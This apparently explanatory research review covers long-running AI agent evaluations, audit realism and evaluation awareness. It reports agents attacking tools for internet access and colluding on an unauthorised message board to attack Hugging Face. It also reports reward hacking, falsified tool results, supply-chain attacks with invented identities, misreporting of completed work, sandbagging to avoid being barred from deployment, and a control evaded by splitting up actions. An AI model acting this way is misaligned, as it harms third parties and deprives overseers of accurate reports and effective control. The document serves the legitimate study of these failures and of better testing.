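An ordinary obstacle, such as a missing file, can lead to unwanted behaviour over a long run. In May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. According to OpenAI's technical report on the later Hugging Face incident, the agent worked on the task for an extended period and eventually tried, without success, to get internet access by attacking one of the few tools it had. A tester who noticed the missing documents would normally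 fix the task, but files often go missing in real research projects.

UK AISI had a similar incident while comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. Agents went outside the test, and some tried to deceive real people without being told to. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that configuration errors had led some agents to wrongly believe that the task had no permitted solution. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but that this doesn't fully explain what happened.

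Agents' tendency to keep trying when blocked, and sometimes to break rules, is well documented. It is less certain that the block causes the rule-breaking, since hard tasks also tend to run longer. Giving agents working and broken versions of the same task, with the same time limit, would help separate the effect of the block from those of difficulty and run length.

### Forgotten instructions and drifting goals

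OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. This is better evidence than a correlation, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and the behaviour improved. But the company gives no figures for either finding.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that better memory probably helped but doubts that forgetting was the main problem. He argues that the model's goals were overriding its instructions. The scanner case supports him, because the model described the control it was evading. In the NanoGPT case, the model may have forgotten the instruction to use only Slack, or it may have remembered it and given the contest's rules priority. Testers could pause such a run and ask the model to list its instructions. If it still can, forgetting is not the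 explanation.

A related problem is *goal drift*, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it was given at the start. Researchers have studied it in controlled simulations where the agent later meets competing goals or spends a long time on an intermediate goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more when long tasks were combined with adversarial pressure and a need to adapt. The researchers found evidence that agents became more prone to pattern-matching deeper into their context, continuing what they had been doing instead of returning to their instructions.

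Newer models seem better at resisting pressure to abandon a goal, but they can still pick up goal drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the stronger models often adopted the drift and failed to correct it.

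This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task, where errors in the history led to more errors. It suggests that what a history contains may matter more than its length. A laboratory that hands a half-finished project from an old model to a new one would unintentionally recreate the conditions of this experiment. Whether the effect is as strong in research as in simulated trading is still unknown.

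### Instructions that arrive with the work

Real projects contain many instructions written by people who knew nothing about the agent's task. In the training-recipe project, for example, an old setup guide might include an instruction for everyone to copy finished models to a shared folder, while the researcher has asked the agent to keep its results private. The agent has to work out that the researcher's request takes priority.

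The NanoGPT incident is only one example of this kind of conflict, and it doesn't show whether timing matters, because OpenAI doesn't report when the model read the contest's instructions. A conflicting instruction may be more dangerous late in a run, when the user's own instruction is far back in the context. This is an inference, but a plausible one given the memory problem, and testers could easily check it by placing the same setup guide at different points in a task.

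### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

Many safety controls judge actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI warns that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, and gives the scanner case as its example.

To see how this might happen in research, suppose the agent working on the training recipe opens the file of test questions to check its format. It later copies the file to its own folder because the original is slow to load. The next day it merges all the data in that folder to build a larger training set. The new recipe gets an excellent score because the model has trained on the test questions. A control that reviewed each action separately would probably have allowed all of them, and the agent might not have intended to cheat.

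OpenAI documents that its model got past a control by splitting up what the control was looking for. It has not published how often innocent-looking steps add up to a harmful sequence. A short test gives the agent less opportunity to build such a sequence, and its judge can read the whole transcript at once. A judge that sees a long run in pieces may miss how they connect. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session.

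### When many agents share a system

The tests in the earlier sections each examined one main agent, sometimes with helpers. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

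The main board began when one agent decided, after hours of work, that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a service that other agents could see. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. It eventually directed or influenced hundreds of others.

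Agents soon discovered how to produce the expected answers without solving their tasks. But they believed, from reading about ExploitGym, that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (getting a good score in an unintended way), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

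The agents' reasoning provides some of the best evidence of goals changing through interaction. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was not its assigned target. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A different agent wrote that its task was "originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." This agent still remembered its original task, which again suggests that forgetting can't explain every case.

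Some agents left the board, objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. That percentage doesn't apply to the model in general, because METR's data cover only agents that used the board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never did.

#### Why testing agents separately would miss this

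The bound from clean audits holds only if runs are independent, and the message board meant they were not. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a one-in-20,000 chance of starting an unauthorised board. The company should expect one bad run if the agents are isolated, but if they can find each other's messages, that run could draw in hundreds more. Testing the agents one at a time would reveal the chance of starting a board, but not how many others would join.

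The incident is only partly evidence about interaction, because OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training, where agents had received rewards after probing their surroundings for shortcuts. Serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run for the internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5%.

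OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later preliminary experiments with the company's production harness and system prompt, the tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The July evaluation may therefore have overstated the same model's tendency to do this in a product, whereas the usual worry is that tests understate unwanted behaviour.

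OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents to occur together. The scale was unusual, but a laboratory running thousands of research agents on shared computers should expect all three conditions, since some research ideas can't work and agents often need to exchange results.

#### How much the investigators could check

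Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, which was too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for the analysis. The analysis agents made mistakes, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One did not clearly state that an agent had been acting maliciously. METR also could not rule out that the analysis agents lied, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

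Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer, which is reassuring if the analysis is right. Agents had deliberately falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples the team saw were small and obvious tests. An automated audit of 30 turns has none of these difficulties, but the judge of a project lasting several weeks would face many of them.

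### Whether length raises the risk per step

These cases show that long runs give agents more opportunities to misbehave, but they don't show that the risk of misbehaviour per step rises as a run goes on. OpenAI reports that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, but a constant risk per step would produce the same pattern.

Measuring the risk per hour can also mislead. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible and carry a 2% risk of rule-breaking per hour, while the rest carry a 0.1% risk per hour and take less than five hours. At the start, the average risk is about 0.5% per hour. After five hours, only the impossible tasks are still running, so the average is 2%. The measured risk has roughly quadrupled, although the risk within each run has stayed the same. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which runs on the hardest tasks dropped out and made the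 failure rate appear to fall.

There is some evidence of a real increase in unwanted behaviour over long runs. Arike and colleagues found more pattern-matching deeper in the context, OpenAI found worse memory for instructions, and the Hugging Face agents often turned to less acceptable methods over time. But the Hugging Face agents also kept learning about new opportunities, so their situation changed as the run went on.

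To settle whether the length of a run itself makes agents more likely to break rules, testers could place the same situation at step 10, step 300 or step 3,000 of otherwise identical tasks. The situation could be a blocked upload, with a request for it in a project file and a user instruction forbidding it. Testers would then count how many agents broke the rule in the next 50 steps. Similar rates at all three points would mean that longer runs are riskier mainly because they contain more such situations. Short tests could then predict the risk of a long run reasonably well, provided someone knew how often these situations arose in real work.

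If the rate rose, testers could rerun the step-3,000 version with one thing changed:

- Repeat the user's instruction just before the blocked upload. If the rate falls back, the agent had probably lost track of it.
- Replace the history with an equally long one that contains no failed attempts. If the rate falls back, earlier failures were the problem, not length.
- Remove messages from other agents but keep everything else, which would isolate their influence.

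All the agents in each version should start from prepared histories. Otherwise, only agents that neither finished nor got caught earlier will reach step 3,000, and they may differ from the rest. The histories should also come from the model being tested, since *Inherited Goal Drift* found that a weaker model's history can change behaviour.

The number of runs needed depends on how common the behaviour is. To distinguish a 10% rate from a 20% rate by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% significance level), testers would need about 200 runs of each version. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each. Testers should therefore use situations in which agents break the rule fairly often, even if those situations are rare in practice.

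### Serious behaviour inside a simulation

Simulations can already reveal serious misconduct. On September 28, 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing that month, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack inserts harmful code into software that other programs depend on. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

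The institute tested the model before its release, without connecting it to live systems, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The attacks fell outside the scope of the agents' security task. The institute later reworded the task to explicitly limit the agents to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after this change.

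Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the other models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have said no, so the lack of one may have raised the rate of unwanted behaviour. But agents that run overnight will often get no useful answer either.

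Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that a summary of earlier failed attempts preceded the unauthorised proposal, but doesn't make clear whether the testers or the model wrote the summary. If the testers did, it was a useful shortcut, because it put the model in the position of an agent that had been stuck for a long time and saved them from running all the earlier steps.

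Simulations can also be long. In December 2026, UK AISI reported on models attacking a well-defended simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. That test measured capability, and the network had no real users and none of the old, disorganised systems found in most organisations. Adding these may be harder than making a simulation run longer.

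The institute says the main limitation of its supply-chain result is simulation awareness, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing that its environment was artificial. The institute used past incidents to assess the model, and it says that finding entirely new kinds of failure is an open problem.

OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of results from a simulation using internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a monitor raised 34 of its more serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

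Both results can be right, because the two tests counted different things and the UK test deliberately created a tempting situation. Astra received a serious flag in about one in 1,600 ordinary tasks and completed an attack in nearly one in three UK runs. If one real task in 10,000 led to a situation like the one in the UK test, about three of 30,000 agents with one task each would face it. At the UK rate, about one of those three would complete an attack if nothing stopped it. Astra could therefore be safer than Sol on most tasks but more dangerous on the rare task where it gets stuck.

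## Whether models can tell a simulated test from real work

If Astra noticed that UK AISI's supply-chain test was a simulation, it might have behaved better because it expected someone to check. It might also have tried an attack it would never try in real work, because it believed the developers and their software were fictional.

### How suspicion biases a result

Suppose that a test and real use differ only in how often the model suspects a test. Let $a_s$ be the share of simulated runs in which it does, and $a_r$ the share of real runs. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misconduct when it is suspicious and $m_0$ its rate when it is not. The gap between the simulated and the real rate is then

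$$G = (a_s - a_r)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Knowing how often a model recognises tests is not enough to correct an audit result, or even to tell whether it is too high or too low. For example, a model might suspect a test in 90% of audits and 10% of real runs. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 20% of the time otherwise, its misconduct rate will be 2.9% in audits and 18.1% in real runs. If it instead misbehaves 20% of the time when suspicious and 1% of the time otherwise, the rate will be 18.1% in audits and 2.9% in real runs.

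Researchers have found that models sometimes mistake tests for real work and real work for tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

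Success seems to have depended most on what the models thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in 22.8% when they thought it tested resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads). An agent that believes this has a reason to ignore any warning it finds. But the guesses were not randomly assigned, so an unclear warning could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

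A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows the opposite error. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Since nothing else changed, the line probably caused the drop for Fable 5.2, but this is one task and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary benchmark task that was not designed as a trap.

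*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers made models more or less aware of being tested. The effects varied in size and direction between models. In one study of open-weight models, adding or removing remarks about testing barely changed the models' answers.

Evaluators have sometimes decided they couldn't rely on a result at all. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often mentioned being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

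### Measuring recognition

Testers have three main ways to measure whether a model recognises a test: counting how often it says so unprompted, asking it directly, and having it compare test transcripts with real ones.

#### Spoken suspicion

Testers usually measure recognition by having a judge model search transcripts for unprompted remarks about testing. This gives roughly a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 had a detection rate of 45.5%, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But its rate of spontaneous remarks was only 2.3%, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

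A model may still behave differently in tests after remarks about testing are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable remarks about testing. One model still used the annotation 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used it 65.3 points more often.

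The bound is only rough because a model's remarks don't always reflect its beliefs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used simulations of a real security incident, found that models often described internet services as real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another. Scores for spoken awareness also depend on the judge model. On 65 transcripts that a person had rated, one older judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 with the person's, while the average of two newer judges correlated at 0.80.

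Researchers want to detect whether a model recognises a test from its internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. But a model can distinguish two kinds of prompt without concluding that either is a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while avoiding mentioning testing in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from activations, and none worked reliably. The model added the symbol mostly on exam-style questions and almost never in agent scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would work in a sabotage audit.

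#### Direct questioning

Testers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family.

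Results from asking a model directly are closer to an upper bound on recognition, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. The bound holds even if the question makes the model more suspicious, because the true level is then lower still. It fails if the model hides what it knows, and nobody has tested for that. A working agent can also probe its surroundings for signs of a simulation, which the reader of a finished transcript can't do.

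The model that produced the real transcripts also affects the score. All the models tended to rate sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than sessions produced by other models. So a test that compares one model's real sessions with another model's simulated ones may partly measure the difference in style between the two models.

#### Paired comparison

Souly and colleagues checked their harness by having a judge model compare pairs of transcripts, one test and one real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic. The rate is 50% if the judge can't tell the two apart, and 10% if it picks out the test transcript in nine pairs out of ten.

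Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, prefer this paired comparison to asking for a realism rating from 0 to 10. Their judge sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. Paired comparison gives a smoother scale for measuring improvements. Like direct questioning, it is nearer to an upper bound on how well models recognize tests, and it may make recognition easier than it is at work, where an agent never has a real session to compare with.

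### Giving the simulator real materials

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code, with an index and notes, to use in place of invented ones. They ran 50 audits based on five scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor, target and judge. In each scenario, a user asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass. The target could cheat only by tampering with the tests or writing code to fool them.

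The average realism win rate against real Claude Code sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor now had to track more complicated code.

Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. Either its suspicions had little effect on its cheating, or the audits were still too unrealistic to allay them. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% sure which situation they are in. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor receives, so the unchanged rate may be specific to this model and these scenarios.

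The choice of real transcripts matters a great deal. The main result used 25 low-stakes sessions from one researcher's work, so a judge might pick the more dramatic transcript as the test. To address this, Kissane and colleagues assembled a second set of 30 real transcripts, split equally among Claude Code sessions, chats with harmful requests, and chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

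Against this mixed set, an audit in which the target could resist its own shutdown had a win rate near 0%, even with real materials. A more detailed and plausible scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. As in the UK institute's case study, the task was the main clue. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with each other, it also ranked the chats with harmful requests as the least realistic. An audit about harmful behaviour may therefore score below 50% against ordinary sessions even if the simulation is perfect.

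### Refining each step of the simulation

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spend more computing power on every action the auditor takes. They call the method *critique refinement*, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation so far and the draft, and explains how to make it look more like real use.
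3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. A copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts on each turn and put each through two rounds of criticism and rewriting. Copies of the target then picked one of the four results in a knockout tournament, and only the winner entered the conversation. This took about 31 model calls per turn instead of one.

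The researchers ran 149 of Petri's scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, a limit of 30 turns and no rollbacks. They compared the transcripts with 20 real chats and 20 real Claude Code sessions, using the target model as the judge. The table also includes results from their coding audits in a real harness, which used 12 other scenarios and 12 rewordings of them.

| Target | Standard audit | With critique refinement | Standard coding audit | Coding audit in a real harness |
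|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

These are large relative gains, but Opus 4.8 still picked out the refined audits 93% of the time. Stated suspicion also fell, though GPT-5.5 had shown little to begin with. More rounds helped further, and the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 reached 34% with a single draft and 16 rounds.

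A high win rate doesn't always indicate realism. In a variant of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked even the standard audits above real transcripts 66% of the time. The real transcripts all involved harmful requests or users in unusual situations, so Haiku may have found them stranger than the audits.

#### The cost to the scenario

The easiest way to make a suspicious scenario realistic is to remove the suspicious part. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score from 0 to 1 how faithfully the auditor carried out its instructions. With refinement, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell modestly for the other three models.

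GPT-5.5's advice caused the drop in score. On ten scenarios with especially large drops, replacing it with Opus 4.8 as the critic restored much of the score, while replacing it in its other roles did not. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's purpose in about 9% of its critiques, and Opus 4.8 did so in 49%. Realism still improved on the scenarios where the auditor followed its instructions, so the auditor drifting off the subject doesn't explain the whole gain.

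Using the target as critic and selector also gives it some influence over its own test. To pass, a model could steer the auditor away from difficult situations. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this and expect they could detect it in current models.

#### Spending the money on more attempts

A tester could use the same computing budget for more attempts instead of refinement. Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed the auditor 235 turns and let it roll back, which gave a median of eight branches per audit for Sonnet 4.6. The most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refinement on the same comparison data.

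The longer audits found more misconduct than the refined audits if the tester took the worst branch. But this compares the worst of about eight attempts with a single refined one, and the later branches often strayed from the scenario. With Sonnet 4.6, the worst branch that kept to the scenario scored 0.36 for concerning behaviour, and the refined audits scored 0.35. Running more attempts is still sensible for finding misconduct in a model that rarely adapts to tests, while refinement is more useful when the tester wants to trust a finding of no misconduct.

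### Putting the target in a real harness

The second method, *DISH* (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target inside the real Claude Code program, whereas Souly and colleagues used an imitation. DISH intercepts the messages between the target and the program. The target receives the genuine system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, but the auditor still simulates the user and the tool results.

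As the table shows, DISH raised the win rate for every target, but only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. DISH did not reduce spoken suspicion. Combining it with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

The combination did not reliably help when the researchers recreated ordinary work. They gave the auditor the opening request from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each resulting transcript with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single method stayed below 20%. The task was the same in both transcripts, so these models must have been reacting to the simulated environment or to how the work unfolded in it.

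Models in the UK case study had been much worse at spotting simulated versions of ordinary work. The two studies used different harnesses and transcripts, so the comparison is imperfect, but the change fits OpenAI's warning that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can seem artificial to the next. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and adversarial audits.

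### What the realistic audits drew out

Refined audits were longer as well as more realistic. The share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. The refined audits also approached the harmful request more gradually and put less pressure on the target.

This changed the kind of misconduct they found. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The standard auditor made the market's purpose explicit and asked for MDMA, and every model refused. The refined version looked like ordinary shop software with a customer who wanted reliable sellers. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table, then stopped itself on the next turn.

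Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work. For example, it told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people when it had only written a file and had no email tool. The number of its transcripts with a serious score for misreporting or skipped procedures rose from 5 to 14. False reports would matter a great deal in a research project because the team relies on the agent's account of what it ran.

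GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern. In standard audits, it sometimes took drastic steps such as alerting a regulator, usually after it found documented wrongdoing and was bluntly ordered to stand down. In refined audits, it raised its concerns internally. Those audits rarely included such an order and usually included a manager it could contact.

Ahlqvist and colleagues say that the changes in measured misconduct indicate that evaluation awareness affects audits. Their results don't establish this, because the requests, the length and the available tools changed along with the realism. Opus 4.8 may have misreported more because it had more work to report. To isolate the effect of suspicion, testers would have to keep the scenario the same and change only the clues that it is a test.

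### When real use is odd too

Critics often fault alignment evaluations for being bizarre or putting models under extreme pressure. One objection is that real use is often bizarre too. Some people leave coding agents running unattended overnight in a loop that repeats the same prompt until every test passes. Real system prompts can contain urgent orders in capital letters, and developers leave tools switched on by mistake. A model that doesn't have today's date may treat real news as made up.

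The measurements support the objection. Models voiced suspicion in up to 23.5% of the real Codex runs in Hsu and Arnesen's study, and Kissane and colleagues' judge mistook some real sessions for tests. A tester who removed everything strange could therefore make a test less representative of real work.

Any strangeness in a test has to be of a kind that occurs in real use, and it can produce behaviour that has an innocent explanation. Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 environments for studying models' motives, examined a test in which models seemed to fail arithmetic questions on purpose. The instructions said that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and a document added that any model scoring above 50% would not be. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or lower in about 60% of runs. This looked like an attempt to avoid being barred from deployment, but the model's reasoning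 showed that it often thought the user wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya made the user's intention clear, the rate fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3.

In another of their tests, the code for a guessing game included the location of a file containing the answer, and some models read the file. A model could reasonably take such an obvious leak for part of the puzzle, even though reading the file looks like cheating.

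Whether confusion spoils a test depends on what the tester wants to learn. Confusion undermines conclusions about motives, because a model that acts on a misunderstanding of its instructions isn't showing a wish to preserve itself. But a confused agent can still delete the wrong files, and a test with unclear instructions is a fair guide to how often that will happen if real instructions are unclear in the same way and about as often. In the training-recipe project, three conflicting baselines would be a realistic source of confusion, unlike a note explaining how to escape retraining.

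### Why a realistic test can still be too short

A simulated session in which an agent corrects one spelling mistake could reach a win rate of 50% without helping to predict what the agent does on the third day of a failing project. The win rate depends on the real transcripts the tester has. If these are all short sessions with one user, an audit can match them without including colleagues, shared code or changing goals. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated ordinary work, they cut every transcript before the user's second message, so their result covers only single requests and the agent's responses to them.

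According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 13 paper that tests with a single prompt can miss behaviour that emerges as a conversation develops.

A longer simulation also has more chances to reveal that it is a test. Suppose each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that reveals the test. The chance of at least one such mistake would be about 3% in a 30-turn audit and 95% in a 3,000-turn audit. The real risk per turn probably rises as the audit goes on, since the auditor has to keep its invented files and results consistent with everything it invented earlier.

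The number of model calls is another obstacle. At 31 calls per turn, refining a run of 3,000 turns would take 93,000 calls, many with very long transcripts as input. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest refining only a few crucial turns, which would avoid most of these calls. But the other turns would be less realistic, and in a long run the target has time to notice them.

A simulator has less to invent if the early part of the session is real. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its audits from recorded coding sessions. The audits had a win rate of 0.44, compared with 0.45 for the real sessions they continued.

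## Replaying records of real use with a new model

Continuation audits start from real sessions, but a second model still has to play the user from then on. *Deployment simulation* uses less invented material. It takes the record of a real conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has a new model write the next response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method at OpenAI on chat and coding agents. They wanted to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release, which an audit built around tempting situations can't show.

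### The procedure

Suppose a company has model Y in use and is about to release model X. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from Y's recent conversations. Keep everything in each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have X write the next response, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
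4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading prompt for each, and count how often each occurs.
5. After release, run the same grading prompts on X's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for the simulated traffic. They use the rate of a behaviour $c$ in the simulated responses, $r_c(X \to Y)$, to forecast its rate in real use, $r_c(X)$. If X misstates a tool's results in 20 of 100,000 replayed responses, they forecast a rate of 20 per 100,000 in real use.

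Unlike the sabotage audits, random sampling doesn't require anyone to think of a trigger, such as the retirement email, in advance. A large enough sample of real openings will contain the trigger about as often as it occurs in real use.

Step 5 lets anyone with access to the data check the forecasts, but the check uses the same graders that the forecasts relied on. A grader that misses half of all false claims will probably miss about half both before and after release, so the forecast and measured rates will still agree. Their agreement is evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but it isn't evidence that either rate is correct.

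### Forecasting misbehaviour in chat

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers removed identifying information. They left out corporate accounts, programming sessions and conversations with attached files, so their results describe only part of real use. GPT-5 graded the responses for 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

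The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", tests made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

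Extremist content accounts for part of this gap. It makes up three of the 13 cases, and the difficult prompts found none of it in any model, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the scores are nine out of ten and seven out of ten. A test that never finds a behaviour can't forecast changes in it, but that is a different fault from predicting a change in the wrong direction.

The method also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

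A useful forecast should also beat the simple assumption that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did better than this "no change" forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but the planned statistical test gave no support for its being better overall (p = 0.66). The test scores a forecast $p$ by how surprising it makes the real outcome:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big)$$

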